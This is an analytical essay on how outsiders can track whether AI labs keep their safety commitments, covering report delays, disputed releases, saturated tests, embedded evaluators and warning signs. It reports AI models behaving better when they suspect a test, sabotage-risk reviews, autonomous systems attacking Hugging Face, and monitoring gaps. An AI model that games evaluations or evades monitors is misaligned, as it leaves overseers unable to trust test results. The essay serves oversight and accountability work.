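A tracker should use the median delay, because an average has to leave out reports that are still missing. Suppose a lab publishes one report on the day of release and another 20 days later, and a third is still missing after 60 days. The average delay of the two published reports is 10 days, which understates the true average by more the longer the lab withholds the third. The median of all three is 20 days, however late the last one turns out to be. The tracker should also list the missing report separately.

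A late report is weak evidence of late testing, since a lab could finish every test on time and then take a month to write up the results. The delay still matters because outsiders can't act on results they haven't seen.

Outside reviews take longer still. Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. On 5 November, METR published its review of the section on automated research. METR's view that the July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold therefore became public 113 days after 15 July.

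### Two disputed releases

In February 2026, OpenAI and Google each released a model after what critics considered a breach of the company's own framework. Both accounts come from Gallagher, one of those critics, who also reports the companies' replies.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first OpenAI model to receive a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at this rating, in case the model acted against its developers' intentions. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that went with the rating, but it acknowledged only on page 29 that they might appear to fall short.

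OpenAI said in its defence that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Critics including Adler and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the framework's wording clear. OpenAI's version has some logic, because a model that needs frequent human direction has fewer chances to do serious harm by itself. But OpenAI also says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Without one, the safeguards may never apply, however capable the model becomes.

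Coverage would have been a poor guide to this dispute. If the critics are right, OpenAI ran the relevant cybersecurity test, got a clear result and then did not provide the safeguards, so coverage would have been complete even though OpenAI missed its commitment. If OpenAI is right, the decision depended on an autonomy test it could not run properly, and an honest count of the tests would have shown a gap. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by writing the framework to treat an ability as present until the lab can rule it out.

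Google's case concerned an update to Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult reasoning problems. In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The version released on 12 February scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

When The Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. Asked again, Google said that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, the public had used the new model for seven days while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

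Google may have had a reasonable case on the substance. A model can sometimes score higher simply because it has more time to think, and puzzle-solving is not itself a dangerous ability. However, the promise in the framework concerns performance, and it makes no difference to that promise whether the underlying model is new. A score 2.7 times as high looks like a material increase. What the coverage figure would show depends on facts that only Google has:

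| Possibility | Tests required | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The update did not meet the framework's condition | None | Unaffected |
| It did, and the additional evaluations covered every risk area | All risk areas | Full, but with nothing published at launch |
| It did, and the additional evaluations covered only some areas | All risk areas | Incomplete, though outsiders cannot tell |

Google could have settled most of the argument by publishing the names and dates of the additional evaluations on launch day, even without the results.

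### When most of the tests are saturated

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows how little a full set of tests can establish. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research because the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were saturated. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

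The survey asked whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "Unlikely" and the result would have looked reassuring.

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR thought following up only with the worried respondents could have biased the result, although it saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them. It also objected to the phrase "that we don't expect to see" in the survey's question about capabilities.

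One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic in its original review for counting the missing answer as a negative answer. METR dropped the criticism from its updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Those months of use are good evidence about Opus 4.6, but they came after its release. A lab that needs months of public use to be confident in a model will not have that evidence about its next model when it decides whether to release it.

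Outside evaluators have trouble with saturation too. METR measures how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. Harder tests take time to build, so the share of tests that are saturated could be an early warning. If a lab's tests of one risk area are saturated in March and it has no replacements, it will probably struggle to rule out danger in that area when a stronger model arrives in June.

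### Models that recognise tests

Even a hard test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Upstox, a financial news site, reported that Opus 4.6 explicitly reasoned about whether it was in training or under evaluation and changed its behaviour accordingly. Anthropic found a "moderate effect", with the model generally following safety expectations more closely when it suspected a test.

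The size of the resulting error depends on how often the model is suspicious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of cases when it thinks a situation is real and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious half the time, the evaluation will find:

measured rate = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5%

The true rate in ordinary use would be 4%. If the next version recognised 90% of tests, the measured rate would fall to 1.3%, and the lab might report an improvement even though the model's behaviour in ordinary use had not changed.

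Anthropic doesn't think this caused it to miss important problems in Opus 4.6. It cites better tests, tools that examine the model's internal workings, and observations of the model's behaviour in pilot use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's analysis of whether the model might sabotage its developers' work and agreed that the risk was very low, but would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents.

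Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the related doubt that when a lab reports good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to do well on those tests. A coverage figure would still count all such tests as finished. Labs could make the figure more informative by also publishing how often the model appeared to suspect it was being tested, though this would miss a model that didn't reveal its suspicions.

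### Models used only inside the lab

Anthropic's August report described Model 2, a model the company had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding and agentic work, and found it noticeably better at many internal tasks. In its report, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

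A count based on system cards would leave out Model 2. An appendix to one of Anthropic's risk reports lists all Claude models in order of release. It would be a good basis for a public list of required tests if it also included models without a release date.

Requiring every test for every internal model would be impractical. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release, and most of them may hardly be used. A better rule would base the timing of tests on how a model is used, for example by requiring them before more than a hundred employees have access or before the model can change the company's code on its own.

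The case for testing earlier became stronger in 2026, when OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that the danger often depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere a model is used.

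Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report, four months after it ended. It could have tested every model in every risk area during the eleven months the gap lasted and still missed it. A complete list would therefore need another column for where people or agents use the model.

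### Who can check the count

Only someone inside a lab can confirm most of these figures. Until recently, outside reviewers worked from what the company sent them. For example, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. METR published the review. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

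Anthropic changed the terms in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR can publish its findings without risk of a veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories of sensitive information, which it defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

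In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the same kind of access at his company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including any that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

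The other two have described their terms in more detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers four months of work on whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most relevant to coverage because it describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
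|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people; similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can publish no results on internal-only models |

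Transluce will see at least one internal-only model, so its staff may learn whether OpenAI tests such models properly. The public won't find out, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused. It takes no payment for the pilot and says its access is not "employee-like".

Critics say OpenAI is offering less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak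 to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but agrees that it does not meet Altman's commitment. What OpenAI has announced so far delivers part of that commitment, though Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

Conversations with staff matter for measuring coverage because records may show that a test took place but not that the team had to rush it. Under Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish an employee's account of a rushed test only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, and such a refusal could itself be a useful warning.

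Some critics doubt that embedding can work at all. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it is too small, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Cotra objects that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify.

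Both objections apply more to judgements about risk than to a count of tests. Deciding whether a model is dangerous takes a lot of interpretation, and a friendly evaluator might give the lab the benefit of the doubt. Establishing whether the lab ran a particular test by a particular date is much simpler, and a second evaluator could check it. The count would also reveal few secrets, so a lab would have little reason to redact it.

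The lab would first have to publish the list of required tests, which would also help its own employees. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety work was so compartmentalised that they could never tell "what we had promised, if we had done it" or who was responsible.

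## In past cases, which signs came before the miss?

Labs keep most of the figures discussed so far private, but some signs of trouble are public. For example, safety researchers resign, employees tell journalists that they are worried, or a company closes a safety team, removes a sentence from a policy, or loosens a standard just before a release. Many of these signs appeared at the same time as the miss or after it, so their usefulness as warnings depends largely on their dates.

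### Departures and closed teams

The best-known departures are from OpenAI's Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, who led it with Jan Leike, announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned two days later. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported on 17 May that OpenAI had dissolved the team. On 21 May, Kahn revealed the broken compute pledge. The leaders' resignations therefore came only two days before the team's closure and six days before the public learned about the compute.

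Many of the other departures came later still. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit in April, estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI were left by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Goldman names eight people who left after Sutskever and Leike, so more than half of the decline came too late to warn anyone about the compute pledge.

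Losing 14 of 30 people in about eight months is a lot. If a fifth of the staff normally left each year, only about four would have gone in that time. But Goldman gives no turnover figure for OpenAI's other teams, so we don't know how far the loss exceeded the company's normal rate. Kokotajlo thought his colleagues were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, but he could not speak for all of them, and some may have left for other reasons. Some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could do similar work.

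The one earlier public sign was Sutskever's absence. He had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and after Altman returned he stopped appearing in public, which led to months of speculation. According to Kahn's sources, he never went back to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its compute. Outsiders could not be sure of this, because some press reports said he was still leading the team remotely.

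In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety as its head of safety systems was leaving (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). It was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader.

On 17 August, the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the disagreement is over whether the team still exists. Nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams now cover areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

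Anyone counting closed teams therefore needs to define what counts as closed. A sensible test is whether a named person is still responsible for each commitment the team looked after. OpenAI named the executive in charge of this work only after the newspaper's report. The reported closure came about five months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so it could not have been an early sign of that dispute.

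### Edits to policies

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, reported that the company had abandoned an early promise. In September 2023, Anthropic had committed to defining AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) by the time it reached ASL-3. Opus 4 was its first model with ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete found no public definition of ASL-4.

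Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete objected that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to the next level.

The change was public but hard to find. Anthropic's main version history did not highlight it, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. A reader who commented on the article pointed to notes at the end of version 2.1 of the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dates version 2.1 to 31 March 2025. Anyone who compared the versions then would have known about the change seven weeks before the release, and someone who did so in October 2024 might have known seven months before.

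The same article describes another check that anyone could make on Anthropic's website. TIME had reported that an independent trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. Six months after that date, the site listed only four directors in total.

Anthropic had also removed sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May, eight days before it released Opus 4. It may have been adjusting the standard to what it could meet. But it applied the ASL-3 protections before establishing that Opus 4 needed them, and Obsolete concluded that the company appeared to be following through on most of its commitments. Anyone who took the edit as a sign that Anthropic would release the model without serious protections would have been wrong.

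New versions of a safety policy are too frequent for each one to be a useful warning sign. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. A tracker should count only edits that reduce what the company has to do. Such an edit is often the miss itself, as it was with the ASL-3 standard, and in that case it can warn only about other commitments.

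### Warnings from staff

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. She reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Multiple employees at frontier labs said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

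Two dozen sources are hard to dismiss, but they don't show what share of the staff agrees. Most such warnings are also about danger in general. They can be right even if no company breaks a promise, so nobody can score them as predictions of a missed commitment.

One warning in October 2026 did name a commitment, OpenAI's promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, they wrote to its safety oversight groups urging it to keep that promise, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating an incident for OpenAI.

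On 16 November, 38 days after news of the letter, OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators, with less access than Altman had promised. So far the warning looks correct, because OpenAI has delivered only part of what was promised. If OpenAI gives the evaluators the promised access in 2027, the warning will look more like a false alarm, or like one that led OpenAI to keep its promise.

### Lead times

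The table below covers six misses, two of them disputed. A sign counts only if outsiders could see it before the miss and it concerned the same commitment or the people responsible for it.

| Miss | First public sign | Date of sign | Date of miss | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute pledge | The team's co-leader drops out of sight | Late November 2023 | 17 May 2024 | Almost 6 months |
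| xAI's full safety framework | xAI publishes a draft made up largely of placeholders | 10 February 2025 | 10 May 2025 | 3 months |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic widens the escape clause | 15 October 2024 | 24 February 2026 | 16 months |
| OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex (disputed) | None found | – | February 2026 | None |
| Google's tests of Deep Think (disputed) | None found | – | 12 February 2026 | None |
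| Anthropic's alignment goal | Anthropic loosens one duty (doubtful) | 10 July 2026 | 1 October 2026 | 12 weeks |

These lead times depend on debatable choices. OpenAI's pledge had no schedule, so the table uses the team's closure as the date of the miss. One of Kahn's sources said the compute shortage had existed from the start, in which case there was no public warning. If Sutskever's absence was too ambiguous to count as a warning, the lead time falls from six months to two days.

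For Anthropic's promise to pause, there was arguably a sign even earlier than the wider escape clause. Holden Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically written that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Because that clause was there from the beginning, it couldn't show when a miss had become more likely.

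The alignment goal has the weakest warning sign in the table. The July edit was about publishing changes to Claude's constitution, but Anthropic later fell short on red-teaming, so few people would have seen the edit as a warning.

xAI's draft is the most convincing case. It showed that the company had no finished framework on the day one was due, and xAI then missed its own new deadline as well. A project that is already late is an obvious candidate to be late again, much as a poor CPI early in a defence contract suggests a poor one later.

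Some of the best evidence became public only afterwards.

| Sign | When insiders could have known | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI refuses the Superalignment team's requests for chips | Late 2023 or earlier | 21 May 2024 |
| OpenAI's technology chief reportedly calls the compute pledge unrealistic | Before Leike left in May 2024 | 2026 |
| Anthropic staff feel pressure to declare that models lack dangerous capabilities | Before February 2026 | When Anthropic dropped the promise to pause |
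| Anthropic's red-teaming of its alignment arguments falls short | Probably before 1 October 2026 | 19 October 2026 |

Insiders could have acted on each of these signs while the commitment was still in force. The refused chip requests were much more specific than any resignation because they concerned the resource OpenAI had promised. But they should not count towards the record of public warning signs, since no outsider could have used them.

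### Commitments kept despite the signs

Similar signs also came before commitments that labs kept.

| Sign | Commitment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Almost half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff leave in 2024 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Kept |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause in February 2026 | Finish a data retention report, a second security prototype and automated red-teaming | Kept, on time or early |
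| Anthropic's alignment lead warns in September 2026 that development is becoming too fast to keep safe | Let in embedded evaluators | A METR team started by October |
| OpenAI reorganises safety and reportedly closes its Preparedness team in July 2026 | Follow its safety framework | No documented miss since |

Someone who used departures to predict that OpenAI would miss the Seoul deadline would have been wrong. But the commitment to publish a framework was easy for OpenAI to keep, because it had published a first version in December 2023, before most of the departures. METR still listed OpenAI among the companies with a framework two years later.

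The evaluators are a better test because letting them in required new work and was, as Amodei describes it, voluntary. The last row is provisional because only four months have passed and a miss might not be public yet.

These cases show why a sign must be defined narrowly. If any weakening of safety practice at the same company within the previous year counts, all six misses in the first table had a warning, including the two disputed releases, because OpenAI had cut back its framework and Google had published an overdue safety report in April 2025. But Anthropic also met five roadmap goals, if one accepts the doubtful dates, and all five came within a year of its dropping the promise to pause. The sign's sensitivity and false-alarm rate would therefore both be 100%. With a base rate of 40%, the probability of a miss after a warning would still be 40%.

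### When a warning leads to a correction

Six days after Mills's article, Anthropic announced several measures to slow down, including a six-week delay to pretraining, the initial stage of training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Many reports, including Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), mistakenly described the six weeks as a delay to a release.

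The separate pause in releasing new frontier models has no fixed length because it depends on better filters for detecting misuse. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people who had been making models more capable, are moving to safety and security work. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on future ones. Amodei suggests that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

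The correction has limits. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that smaller-scale research continues, and that Amodei expects it to make up some of the delay, though far from all of it.

Anthropic must have decided on the pretraining delay before the staff warnings became public, because a company spokesperson had already mentioned it in Mills's article, so the public warnings did not cause it. The same fears may have influenced the decision from inside the company, but Amodei said only that no specific incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

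The company also faced a lot of outside pressure. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) notes that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. OpenAI, the other company in Mills's article, told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

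Corrections of this kind make warnings look less accurate than they were. Suppose outsiders issue 20 warnings, each about a different commitment, and 12 of those commitments would be missed if nobody reacted. If labs respond to five of those 12 warnings by fixing the problem, the record will show seven misses and 13 apparent false alarms. The share of warnings that appear correct falls from 60% to 35%, even though the warnings were just as accurate and did more good. A fair record would also include what the lab changed after each warning and whether it had already decided to make that change.

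### How little six cases can show

Even a perfect record on so few cases would prove little. Suppose a sign had come before five misses out of five. If the sign really precedes a fraction p of all misses, and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is p × p × p × p × p, or p⁵. A 95% confidence interval leaves out values of p that would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time:

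p⁵ = 0.025, so p = 0.48

The sign could therefore fail to appear before more than half of future missed commitments. Being equally confident that it appears before at least 90% of them would require about 35 missed commitments, all preceded by the sign.

The actual record is weaker. If we leave out the doubtful edit, three of the six misses had a relevant public sign, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 12% to 88%. The cases are also not independent, since four of the six come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

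Even a few kept commitments would be useful for comparison. No sign here came before all five of five misses and none of five kept commitments, but if one had, the chance of a split that clean by luck would be only 1 in 252. That would be good evidence that the sign carries some information, though its sensitivity and false-alarm rate would still be very uncertain.

### Hindsight and the lack of forecasts

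Critics such as Gallagher chose some of these cases, so the sample is not random. Anyone who searches backwards from a miss will also usually find a sign if there are enough resignations, edits and worried employees to choose from.

Many apparent predictions also became public too late to count as early warnings. Obsolete quotes a senior safety researcher who said in February 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until AI approached human level, when competition would take over. The forecast was reasonable, but Obsolete didn't publish it until 15 months later. GovAI's reviewers likewise doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they said so publicly only after Anthropic had dropped its promise to do so.

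Claims to have predicted the change are hard to check. After it happened, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he had never had any faith in Anthropic's policy and asked for credit. In the discussion of thezvi's post on the policy, a commenter replied that he would gladly give Yudkowsky credit if someone showed him where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty in advance. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht did publish their prediction in July 2024, 19 months before the change, but they gave neither a date nor a probability.

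Forecasting sites could supply both, because they record predictions before the outcome is known. Most of their questions about AI safety concern whether companies will make new commitments. On Metaculus, for instance, AABoyles (2020) asked about a pledge to share extreme profits from AI in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*. The 121 forecasters gave it a 1% chance by 2025, and no major company made one. In *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, RyanBeck (2023) asked how many of those companies would say they intended to follow a code of conduct from the G7 countries. Only one did before the deadline.

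jleibowich and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*, asked about three labs. OpenAI created such a committee before 2025, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. Someone who judged labs by their safety departures in 2024 would probably have guessed the opposite.

Other questions are closer to existing commitments but still don't test whether a lab will keep them. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* resolved as yes the day after Opus 4 came out. Bettors were predicting when Anthropic's safeguards would become necessary, not whether Anthropic would provide them. Another Manifold question, *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research*, resolved as no, but that doesn't show whether the team received its promised compute, since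 it could have failed or succeeded either way.

Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) gave a 10% chance that at least three labs would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. A related question gave a 2.5% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would pause all large training runs for safety reasons by then.

In May 2026, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* gave a 25% chance of an announcement before the end of the year. Anthropic's delay appears to meet the question's terms, which include delaying a product release for safety reasons. But only three people had traded on the question, so the 25% is very weak evidence of what informed forecasters believed. By contrast, Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached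 nearly $10 million.

A useful forecasting question would name the commitment, the deadline and the evidence that would settle it. For example, in July 2026 forecasters could have estimated the chance that Anthropic would record its alignment goal as complete by 1 October. A fall in that estimate during August would have been a dated public warning. A low estimate for the automated red-teaming goal would have been recorded as a false alarm.
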